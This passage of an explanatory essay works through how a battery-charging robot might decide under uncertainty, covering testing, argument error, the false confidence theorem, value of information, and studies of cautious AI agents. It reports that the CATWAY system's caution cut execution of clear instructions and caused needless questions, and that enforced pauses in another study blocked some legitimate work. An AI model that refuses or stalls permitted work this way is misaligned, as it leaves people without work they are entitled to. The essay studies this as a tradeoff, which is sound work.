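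The robot's judgement is yes-or-no, so the very poor results for ranges probably exaggerate how wrong a battery engineer would be. But the tournament forecasters learned how their predictions turned out, as weather forecasters do every day. An engineer who certifies batteries may go a career without seeing one explode, so they get little chance to discover that a 95% should have been 80%.

### How many safe charges would be enough

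Testing can replace some of this judgement. Suppose a type of pack explodes on 5% of charges. The chance that n charges in a row are all safe is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. After 59 charges without an explosion, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that the explosion rate is below 5%. If one pack explodes during testing, the owner needs 93 charges in total to make the same claim.

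For small failure rates, the number of failure-free charges needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free charges needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,001, the break-even level near people | About 150,000 |

A robot that charges once a day would need about 410 years to complete 150,000 charges, but a fleet of 500 robots charging twice a day could do it in five months. The test charges also have to resemble the ones the owner cares about, so tests on new packs in a warm laboratory would reveal little about old packs in a cold warehouse.

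The 95% in the table describes the testing method, like the 95% of a confidence interval. To turn test results into a credence, the owner has to assume how plausible each failure rate was before testing. Under Laplace's rule of succession, every rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible, and the chance that the next charge fails after n safe charges is 1/(n + 2). After 59 safe charges, that is 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Someone who was 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, and assumed the worst about everything else, would have to allow for a risk of 9.75%. Laplace's rule gives a much lower figure because it spreads the remaining doubt over many possible rates.

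Some failure rates are too low to verify by testing, so claims about them have to rest mostly on calculation. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

### When the calculation may be wrong

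A calculated risk, like the one-in-a-billion estimate discussed earlier, assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and obtain the full probability from

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an engineer calculates that the chance of an explosion is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the chance of an explosion is 5%. The full probability is

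0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000501,

or about 1 in 2,000. Near people, charging looks worth about 95 if the robot uses the engineer's figure, and about −2,400 if it uses the full one. For the charge to be worthwhile, the chance that the calculation is wrong would have to be below about 1 in 2,600.

That is a demanding standard. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though an arithmetical slip can kill. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

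Ord and colleagues sort the mistakes by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric ones. A battery engineer could likewise misunderstand how cells age, leave the charger out of the model, or misplace a decimal point.

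The safety case for the Brookhaven collider had a flaw of this kind, besides the mistake about accumulated risk that Kent found. Part of the argument was that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the paper that had put the collider's ten-year risk below 2 in 100 million. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far above that bound.

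If a risk estimate of one in a million is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. With a middling estimate, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Argument error makes little difference to the robot's original 5% because that figure is already much larger than one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and the risk is then 50%, the total rises only to 5.45%.

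Any argument might be mistaken, but adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a mistake. If two independent calculations each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the engineer's example, the total risk then falls to about 1 in 170,000, which is low enough to charge near people. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way: that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably not lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

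They still thought the analysis was insufficient, given the stakes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke at Oxford of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With a figure that small, the real risk depends almost entirely on how likely the physics is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

### The false confidence theorem

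Balch, Martin and Ferson identified a different problem, which can arise even when the data are honest and the arithmetic is correct. Satellite operators estimate two objects' paths from imperfect tracking data, then calculate the probability that they will collide. Call the objects' combined radius R and the standard deviation of the error in their estimated separation S. In a simplified version where the error is the same in every direction, the calculated probability of a collision can never exceed

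1 − e^(−R²/2S²),

even if the best estimate is a direct hit. When S is ten times R, which Balch and colleagues say is common, the maximum is about 0.5%. The operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. Worse tracking raises this confidence further, because it spreads the probability over a larger area and leaves less of it in the small region where a collision would occur. Engineers call this probability dilution.

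Operators can compensate by acting on very small probabilities. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error S is ten times the combined radius R, but only 65% at twenty times and none beyond about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the threshold would miss every collision if the error were more than 170 metres.

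The false confidence theorem generalises the example. It applies to any method that represents uncertainty about a fixed quantity by spreading probability smoothly over its possible values. For any confidence level and any frequency below 100%, there is some false claim to which the method will assign at least that much confidence at least that often. For 95% confidence, the proof uses a region around the true value so small that the method almost never assigns it more than 5% probability. The claim that the value lies outside this region is false, but because probabilities must sum to 1, the method almost always assigns it at least 95%.

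Suppose a loose plug will cause a fire only if it sits within a particular one-millimetre band, and the robot's camera is so blurred that the robot treats every position across a 20-millimetre range as equally likely. The robot will be at least 95% confident that the connection is safe wherever the plug is, including inside the band.

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them on evidence, don't find this troubling. One commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the theorem's importance, compared the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside the circle. Others pointed out that two satellites we know nothing about probably won't collide, because space is large and collisions are rare. Low confidence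 in a collision is then correct, and better tracking helps by revealing the exceptions.

The two sides are counting different errors. Balch and colleagues ask how often an operator will be confident of safety when the satellites are on a collision course, which may be every time. A Bayesian looks at the cases where the operator is 99.5% confident of safety and asks how often the satellites are safe, which may be 99.5% of the time. Both can be true, just as a robot that reports 95% for every pack in the warehouse can be calibrated and still miss every bad one. The break-even formula requires the Bayesian's figure, so the theorem doesn't refute it. A robot with a blurred camera that charges in the metal box will do as well on average as the formula predicts, provided that plugs actually end up in the band one time in 20.

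That proviso is often doubtful. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, shows that NASA's usual calculation assumes every distance and direction of miss was equally likely before any tracking. The assumption may be reasonable for an operator with no information, but it needn't match how often near misses happen. Combining the individual probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope gives a 1.2% chance of a collision between 2021 and 2024, but Morris and colleagues warn against reading this as 12 collisions in every 1,000 such periods.

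Statisticians also disagree about how often the theorem matters in practice. Ryan Martin, who coauthored it, concedes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) that such false claims obviously exist, in a sense, and that this is partly why statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously. He shows that a claim is especially vulnerable when it places something outside a compact region with no dents or holes. "The satellites will miss" and "the plug is outside the band" are both claims of this kind. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also rejects the view that false confidence affects only trivial claims.

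In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) found the worst cases of false confidence where analysts combine several uncertain quantities non-linearly. In one simulation, the true ratio of two averages was 10, and each dataset had 100 measurements of each quantity. In over 80% of datasets, the Bayesian calculation gave at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio differed from 10 by more than 4. But both averages were tiny compared with the noise, so the data contained very little information about their ratio.

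In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) propose a calculation that limits how often a method gives high confidence in safety when there is danger. In their example, two satellites will pass 1.99 units apart, and they collide if they come within 2.00. With a measured separation of 5 and an error of 2.5, the Bayesian calculation gives just over 95% confidence in a miss, and theirs gives 78%. Among satellites on the very edge of colliding, their method gives more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time. But the 78% is not a credence, so an owner can't simply put it into the break-even formula. Balch and colleagues hold that confidence distributions, the tool used here, can also produce false confidence, and Cunen and colleagues claim to avoid it only for statements about intervals.

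Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite that contains its true position with high confidence, and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. With regions of 99.9% confidence, this caps the rate of collisions at about 0.2%. The NASA practitioners Hejduk, Snow and Newman reply in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that remedies for dilution can create a lot of extra work. They think an operator should need positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry risks such as stuck thrusters. The two groups disagree partly about how burdensome caution is. A robot that loses nothing by holding back has less reason to accept a diluted 95% than a satellite operator whose alternative is a risky manoeuvre.

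### Much evidence and little evidence

Hejduk and colleagues explain dilution with two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident that they aren't side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, we can be almost as confident, but only because any two cars are unlikely to be neighbours, and one look could show that these two are.

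The economist John Maynard Keynes called this difference the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds weight. Suppose one robot has records of 2,000 similar packs, of which 1,900 charged safely, and another has records of 20, of which 19 did. Both use the proportion that charged safely as their confidence, so both are 95% confident. If the next pack explodes, the first robot's confidence falls to 94.95% and the second's to 90.5%. It would take three explosions in a row to bring the second robot below the break-even confidence for the metal box, and 281 to bring the first below it.

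For a single charge judged by expected value, the two robots should do the same thing, because the formula uses only the credence. Weight matters more when the robot could still learn something before acting or will reuse the same estimate many times. It also matters to an owner who wants protection in case the estimate is badly wrong.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers one form of such protection for AI systems. For each theory of how the world works, the system multiplies the theory's probability, given the data, by the chance of harm if the theory is true. Its estimate is the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product. Suppose the robot gives 88% to the theory that its pack is sound and can't explode, 10% to the theory that it is worn and has a 30% chance of exploding, and 2% to the theory that it is faulty and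 certain to explode. The average risk is 3% + 2% = 5%. The worn-pack theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 30%, and the robot should hold back even in the box. If long records had instead left the robot with a single theory, that such packs explode on 5% of charges, its cautious estimate would be 5% and it could charge there.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true risk will not exceed the cautious estimate if there is enough independent data and one of the candidate theories is correct. With little data, there is no such guarantee. If the battery pack in the example is faulty, even 30% is far too low.

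### Whether 5% is a believable risk for a battery

Battery engineers often quote a rate of about one serious failure per 10 million lithium-ion cells from good manufacturers. At that rate, a pack of 100 cells would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure during its life. If the pack lasts for 1,000 charges and any failure happens while charging, the chance per charge is about 1 in 100 million, and the robot's 5% is 5 million times higher than that.

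A 5% risk on a single charge is also more than 500 times the rate of overheating reported when Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone was recalled. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the recall in September 2016, Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating batteries, out of about a million phones sold there. That is about 1 phone in 11,000 over a few weeks of use.

An ordinary warning light wouldn't justify estimating a 5% risk of explosion. Suppose an alarm always sounds before an explosion but also sounds on one safe charge in 1,000. If the risk was 1 in 100 million before the alarm, it is still only about 1 in 100,000 afterwards. Reaching 5% would take evidence about 5 million times as likely to come from a pack that will explode as from one that won't. A swollen or punctured cell might be strong enough evidence, since almost no healthy pack has one. So a well-founded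 5% estimate implies a specific, serious fault, which the robot should be able to name. If it can't, the estimate probably comes from a poor sensor, a programmer's default, or the robot's ignorance of how rarely batteries explode.

The low rates need the same scrutiny. Boeing had estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two of them failed within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in that many hours would have been about 1 in 20,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong. Cell failure rates also leave out the rest of the equipment, such as the charging unit that started the Andover fire.

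An owner who starts from the published rates should therefore allow for the possibility that this pack is an exception. Suppose the risk per charge is 1 in 100 million for a healthy pack and 5% for a seriously faulty one. The robot can then charge near people only if the chance that its pack is seriously faulty is below about 1 in 2,500.

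## Testing, asking, waiting or shielding before acting

At 95% confidence the robot shouldn't charge in the room, but it doesn't have to run out of power. It could test the battery pack, put a fireproof shield around the charger, ask somebody, or wait until it knows more. Each option has a drawback, and the gains and losses that set the break-even confidence also determine how large a drawback is worth accepting.

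### Testing the pack

Suppose a test passes 90% of safe packs and 10% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 packs like the robot's, 950 are safe and 50 are dangerous. The test passes 855 of the safe ones and 5 of the dangerous ones, so after a pass the robot's confidence should be 855/860, or 99.4%. The robot still shouldn't plug in, because the room version requires 99.5%, even though the test has cut its doubt from 5% to about 0.6%.

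Odds make it easy to account for a second test. The robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the pack is safe. A safe pack is nine times as likely to pass a test as a dangerous one, so each pass multiplies the odds by nine, as long as the tests' errors are independent.

| Passes in a row | Odds that charging is safe | Confidence | Value of charging in the room | Value of charging near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
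| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% | −905 | −249,905 |
| 1 | 171 to 1 | 99.4% | −17 | −28,970 |
| 2 | 1,539 to 1 | 99.94% | +87 | −3,147 |
| 3 | 13,851 to 1 | 99.993% | +99 | −261 |
| 4 | 124,659 to 1 | 99.9992% | +99.8 | +60 |

Charging in the room becomes worthwhile after two passed tests, and charging near people after four. A failed test divides the odds by nine, so it cancels one pass.

The +87 is the value of charging once the pack has passed twice, and many packs won't. To judge the plan beforehand, the robot has to include the occasions when a test stops it. A safe pack passes both tests 81% of the time and a dangerous one passes both 1% of the time, so the plan is worth

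0.95 × 0.81 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 20,000 = 76.95 − 10 = 66.95,

or about 67 before paying for the tests. Under this plan a failure on the first test makes the second unnecessary, so the robot runs 1.86 tests on average. The plan is better than holding back if each test costs less than about 36.

Near people, a plan that requires four passed tests before charging is worth about 37. Requiring a fifth raises this to about 54, because it cuts expected explosion damage from 25 to 2.5 and loses only about 6 in missed good charges. Four passes are the fewest that justify charging near people, but a robot should run a fifth test if testing takes little effort.

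Repeating a test helps much less if the test can't detect some faults. Suppose 1% of dangerous packs have a hidden fault and always pass, while the pass rate for dangerous packs as a whole is still 10%. Two passes then bring the odds that a pack is safe to only 846 to 1, which is enough to charge it in the room. A third brings them to about 1,289 to 1, but further passes lower them, because a safe pack should fail one test in ten and a pack with the hidden fault never fails. Charging near people requires odds of 50,000 to 1, so no number of passes justifies it. In this simple model, a failure after three passes would even raise the odds, since it would rule out the hidden fault, but an engineer would be rash to charge a pack beside people because it failed a test.

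The robot needs a different kind of test, such as a scan of the cells if the first test only measured voltage. If the new test is as accurate as the old one and can detect the hidden fault, three passes on the old test and two on the new one bring the odds to about 104,000 to 1.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected value of an agent's best choice if it will have the information before choosing, minus the expected value of its best choice without it. For an agent that maximizes expected value, this is also the most it should pay for the information. The two amounts can differ for a cautious agent. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the gain in expected utility from information from the highest price worth paying for it.

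Information has value only if at least one possible result would change the decision. In the room, a first test has value only because a second can follow it, since after one test the robot should hold back whether the pack passes or fails. After two passes, a third test is worth about 1.7, because a failure would return the odds to 171 to 1 and the robot would not charge. After three passes, a fourth test is worth nothing, because the robot should charge whatever the result.

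In the metal box the robot already has enough confidence to charge, so a test is useful only as a way of stopping it. One test raises the value of the decision from 70 to

0.95 × 0.90 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 500 = 83,

a gain of 13. If the pack passes, a second test is pointless, because a failure would only return the robot to 95%, which is enough in the box. If the pack fails, a second test is worth about 45, because a pass would let the robot charge after all. So the robot should check a pass again in the room and a failure again in the box.

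A perfect test would let the robot charge exactly when charging is safe, which is worth 95 on average. Without the test, the robot's best choice is worth 70 in the box and 0 in the room or near people, so the test adds 25 in the box and 95 in the other two cases. It adds no more near people than in the room because the robot can avoid the loss in both by not charging. A robot that would otherwise have charged in either case would gain much more from a warning.

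The same distinction matters for software agents that carry out long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing whether stepping in now would change the outcome is more useful than knowing an agent's chance of failing. A quick question could rule out an unlikely failure, even when no question or pause would prevent a more likely one.

### Shielding the charger

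A shield reduces the possible damage but provides no information about the battery. Suppose a steel cabinet around the charger turns the room version into the contained version. Charging at 95% confidence then has a value of 70. Without the cabinet, the robot would hold back, which has a value of 0, so the cabinet is worth up to 70 per charge. For a robot that would charge even without protection, which has a value of −905, the cabinet is worth up to 975 per charge.

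An owner deciding what to do needs the first figure, because the second is accurate only for someone who would otherwise make a bad decision. A cabinet that costs 20,000 and lasts for 1,000 charges costs 20 per charge, so buying it leaves the owner 50 better off per charge than never charging.

Like the metal box, the cabinet may fail to contain an explosion. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is tolerable in the room but much too high near people, where the expected loss from escaped explosions alone would be 2,500 per charge. With no tests, a cabinet near people would need a failure rate of about 1 in 3,600 or lower.

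Combining a moderately good test with a moderately good shield can work better. Suppose the pack has passed the first test twice but may still have the hidden fault, which repeating that test can't detect. Charging it near people in a cabinet that fails in 1% of explosions is now worth about +40. This advantage depends on the test and the cabinet failing for different reasons. The hidden fault escapes the test but doesn't weaken the cabinet. An unusually violent kind of fault that also escapes the test would remove some of the advantage.

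Law has a well-known version of this comparison. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. The barge company's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. The court had to decide whether the company shared the blame for the loss. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the seriousness L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting the precaution if

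B < PL.

Hand concluded that the company should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, when other vessels were constantly moving the barges around.

For the robot, an unshielded charge in the room has PL = 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000. The cabinet removes all but 25 of this, so B should be compared with the 975 it saves. If the cabinet costs 200, an owner who charges without it is careless by Hand's test. But holding back would be better than buying the cabinet, because it removes the whole 1,000 and gives up only 95 in expected benefit. The cabinet is the better precaution only if it costs less than 70. Hand's inequality can show that someone took too little care, but choosing among several precautions requires comparing them all.

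Courts can rarely put numbers on all three terms of Hand's formula. Two years later, Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* that only the burden of care can ever be estimated numerically, and that often even this is impossible. The formula also has the same difficulties as expected value with deaths and harm to bystanders. Still, applying it means assessing the care the owner took before the accident, when the owner could have acted differently.

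### Asking a person

A robot could also let someone who knows more make part of the decision. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system in which a robot controlled by a language model chooses between executing an instruction, asking about it and refusing it. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the operator sets a loss for each response to each kind.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
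|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each kind, multiplies the losses by the probabilities, and picks the response with the smallest expected loss. Suppose the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, and let p be the probability that it is clear. Executing is better than asking when

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p),

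which gives 18(1 − p) < p, or p > 18/19. The robot should therefore execute only above 94.7% confidence. Refusing has an expected loss of 4p, which is lower than the loss from asking only when p is below 40%. Between 40% and 94.7%, the robot should ask.

If asking were impossible, the robot would compare 20(1 − p) with 4p and execute if p were above 83.3%. The metal box has the same break-even confidence because in both cases a wrong action is five times as bad as a wrong refusal. The option to ask raises the confidence needed to act by more than 11 percentage points. At exactly 95%, the expected losses are 1.00 for executing, 1.05 for asking and 3.80 for refusing, so a robot with these losses should execute, though asking is only 0.05 worse.

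The kind of doubt matters as well as the amount. If the only alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", 83.3% is enough for executing, and if it is "infeasible", 66.7% is enough. With all four kinds in play, the robot should execute when

p(clear) > 5p(ambiguous) + 2p(infeasible) + 18p(unsafe).

A small probability of danger can block an action that a much larger probability of mere confusion would not.

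Derner estimated the probabilities by having a language model classify each instruction ten times and score it for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. He combined the answers using a statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions. He then tested that model, without further adjustment, on other household instructions, on two new settings (a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot), and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers. He used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

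On the household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28. Asking the model directly whether to execute, ask or refuse gave a loss of 0.83, and showing it the table of losses first reduced that to 0.57. In all six model set-ups, Derner compared CATWAY with these two methods and with an unguarded agent that only planned its actions. CATWAY did significantly better in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 in the new settings and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It needed eleven model answers per decision, compared with one for the simpler methods.

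CATWAY let through none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six set-ups, even after a scripted person insisted. This is limited evidence of safety. Direct prompting let through only one unsafe instruction in the same 852 decisions, so CATWAY's advantage came mostly from handling other instructions better. For any one set-up, zero failures in 142 is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.1%, far above the 1 in 50,001 that the battery robot may accept near people. CATWAY's caution also led it to execute fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for direct prompting.

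Derner also tried using only the ten repeated classifications, which were often unanimous. To keep some doubt when all ten answers were "clear", the system added a fraction of an imaginary vote to each of the four kinds. With the losses above, the system executes after ten "clear" answers if that fraction is below 5/12 and asks if it is above. For two of the six set-ups, the fraction set from the household data was slightly above 5/12, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. One of these set-ups, which used the model Gemma 4, gave a unanimous "clear" 42 times in the new settings. All 42 were correct, so each question the robot asked in those cases was needless.

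Ten answers from one model are like ten runs of the same battery test, because a mistake the model makes consistently will appear in all of them. The additional scores helped because they contained information that the votes did not. However, the experiments covered only decisions about written instructions. No robot carried out the plans, and the human replies were scripted. Outside the household setting, two simpler rules fitted to the same data did about as well as CATWAY.

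Asking works like a test, so its value depends on how much the answer can reveal. Derner proves that asking is best when the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from the decision that follows, is less than the expected loss from deciding immediately. Asking a technician who can inspect the pack and always answers correctly would be worth up to 95 in the room. Asking an owner who replies "yes, go ahead" to every question is worth nothing, because a test that passes every dangerous pack can't raise the robot's confidence.

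### Checking only what cannot be undone

A robot that never checks its assumptions would eventually break something, but checking all of them would make it slow. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in a simulation of a rover maintaining equipment near the Moon's south pole. The rover's planner, a language model, and its inventory records could both be wrong. The rover was allowed to take a reversible action on an unverified assumption, but it had to verify every condition before an irreversible one. Two kinds of action counted as irreversible: removing a module from a powered-on unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks it in place.

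Huang and colleagues compared this rule with a stricter one that required verification before every action and a looser one that allowed any action unless the rover knew an assumption was false. They tested each rule in 27 runs on nine difficult missions.

| Rule | Successful runs | Median mission time | Median time relative to the fastest run on the same mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify before irreversible actions | 25 | 991 seconds | 1.10 |
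| Verify before every action | 25 | 1,098 seconds | 1.50 |
| Act unless an assumption is known to be false | 24 | 801 seconds | 1.13 |

Across all the full simulations, including some in which the researchers deliberately inserted premature actions, the looser rule led to 8 harmful irreversible actions in 36 runs, while the compromise led to none in 58. Six of the eight were handovers onto an occupied stand, after which the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up. On that mission, the rover also succeeded more often under the more cautious compromise, in 5 of 7 runs compared with 2 of 9 under the looser rule.

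The rover could often get conclusive evidence quickly. In 17 of the 19 cases where the compromise required a check before an irreversible action, it only had to read a label, which took 5.7 seconds. But a check can take much longer if the robot leaves it too late. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up an item when it needed to read the label, and it could read labels only with an empty gripper. Putting the item down, reading the label and picking the item up again took about eight minutes. For the same reason, the battery robot should test its pack before fitting it into the charger.

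Checking everything could also leave the rover unable to act. In 319 shorter trials, the strict rule ended in a deadlock over what, if anything, was in the gripper. To check, the rover had to put down whatever it might be holding, but the rule didn't allow that until the rover had verified where it could put the object. The compromise let it try, because putting something down is reversible.

The researchers proved that, under the compromise, no irreversible action can go ahead on a false assumption as long as the sensors are right whenever they give a definite reading. In trials with faulty sensors, harmful actions first occurred at an error rate of 5%, in 2 of 1,000 trials. The rover's measured error rate was 0.72%. These results come entirely from simulation, with one language model as planner.

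Some evidence was available only for a limited time. Removing a module from a live unit required permission from Earth, which took about five minutes to arrive, and in most missions Earth dropped below the horizon after 925 seconds. In one run the planner requested permission too late, and the rover had to stop without making the repair. Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock while the language model was running. Under the compromise, the model took a median of 744 seconds per run, so on a real mission the delay could have used up most of the time before Earth set.

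### Acting too soon and thinking too long

Thinking takes time, even when it has no other drawback. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* begins with three robots that each have to rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon. The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it, and does so at once. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to realise that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too.

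Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and has started on another useless proof. The third robot, R2D1, can sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

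More confidence couldn't have fixed R1's mistake. It could have been correctly certain that the wagon would bring out the battery, but its plan left out the outcome that mattered. A battery robot could make the same mistake by testing its pack five times and never noticing the curtain hanging over the charger. The calculations for tests and shields cover only the dangers somebody has thought to include.

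The other two robots illustrate the frame problem, which is how an agent can limit its reasoning to what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the narrow technical version, which concerns how to represent in logic the many things an action leaves unchanged. The philosophical version, which Jerry Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", remains disputed.

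One reply is that people also have limited time and often miss consequences, yet they manage, so a robot needs only a reasonable shortcut. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how to choose the shortcut. That is a strong objection to a general theory of how minds work. The designer of a charging robot has an easier task, because people already know a good deal about what goes wrong with batteries and can write a short list of checks. The list will miss some dangers, but a robot that tried to consider them all would never reach the charger.

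### When to stop checking

In principle, the robot should run another check only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, including harm from delay. Suppose each test of the pack carries a 5% chance that the robot runs out of power before it can charge, and that running out has a value of 0. In the room, this lowers the value of the two-test plan from 66.95 to 66.95 × 0.95² = 60.4. The three-test plan falls from 68.3 to 58.5, so the robot should now stop at two tests. Near people, the best plan still requires five passes and has a value of about 41. Higher stakes can justify more checking even when each check uses up time.

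Working out the value of the next check also takes time, and a robot that did so at every step might end up like R2D1. A designer can avoid this by doing the calculation beforehand and giving the robot a fixed number of checks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends something similar for software agents. When an agent can't confirm something it needs to know, it should run one specific check, then proceed if the check settles the matter and hand the task to a person if it doesn't. The agent should also ask for the specific information missing from a request and get explicit approval before making a serious commitment.

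In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. Between 75% and 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable, so the pauses sometimes interfered with legitimate work. The researchers also argue that common benchmarks encourage agents to guess, because an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps.

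Waiting is most valuable before an action that the robot can't undo. Suppose a technician will arrive in an hour and can tell for certain whether the pack is safe. Charging in the metal box now is worth 70. Waiting is worth 95 minus the harm from an hour without power, so the robot should wait if that harm is less than 25. The robot's 95% confidence is above the 83.3% break-even, but charging now would give up the chance to use what the technician finds. Because of this hidden loss, which Arrow and Fisher described, the robot needs more confidence than usual to charge now. If the robot will learn nothing in the next hour, waiting has no such advantage.

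If the robot could undo the action, it could test whether charging is safe by starting to charge. For example, a charger might start with a very small current and cut the power at the first sign of heat, preventing damage in 99% of dangerous cases. Charging in the room would then be worth 95 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 20,000 = 85, and the robot could begin immediately.

Holding back can also have irreversible results. If Dennett's robots had stayed outside the room, the bomb would have destroyed their battery. If the bomb had a 10% chance of exploding in each minute, a robot that thought for seven minutes would lose the battery more often than not. The robot holding a patient above a bed has a similar deadline, but lowering the patient first would give it time to test the pack, ask for help, or wait.

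## Whether high stakes change what one may believe or only what one may do

Suppose two identical robots have run the same diagnostics on identical battery packs, and each is 95% confident that charging is safe. One stands beside the metal box and the other beside a crowd. Under the break-even rule, the first should charge and the second should not. Suppose also that both packs are safe, since nobody can know something false. May both robots believe that charging is safe, or claim to know it?

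Many philosophers would say that the robot beside the box and the robot near the crowd must be alike in what they know, because they have the same evidence. Others think a robot near the crowd can lack knowledge it would have had beside the box. The answer affects what a robot may tell others. If it reports "safe" beside the box and someone then wheels it over to the crowd, a listener might rely on a report that was good enough only for the box.

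### Belief as high credence

The simplest account of belief is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. It holds that believing a claim means having a credence in it at or above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 90%, both robots believe that charging is safe, and if it is 99%, neither does. Because the threshold is fixed, the crowd doesn't affect what either robot believes. An agent that goes by expected value decides using its credences, and on this account its beliefs only roughly summarize them.

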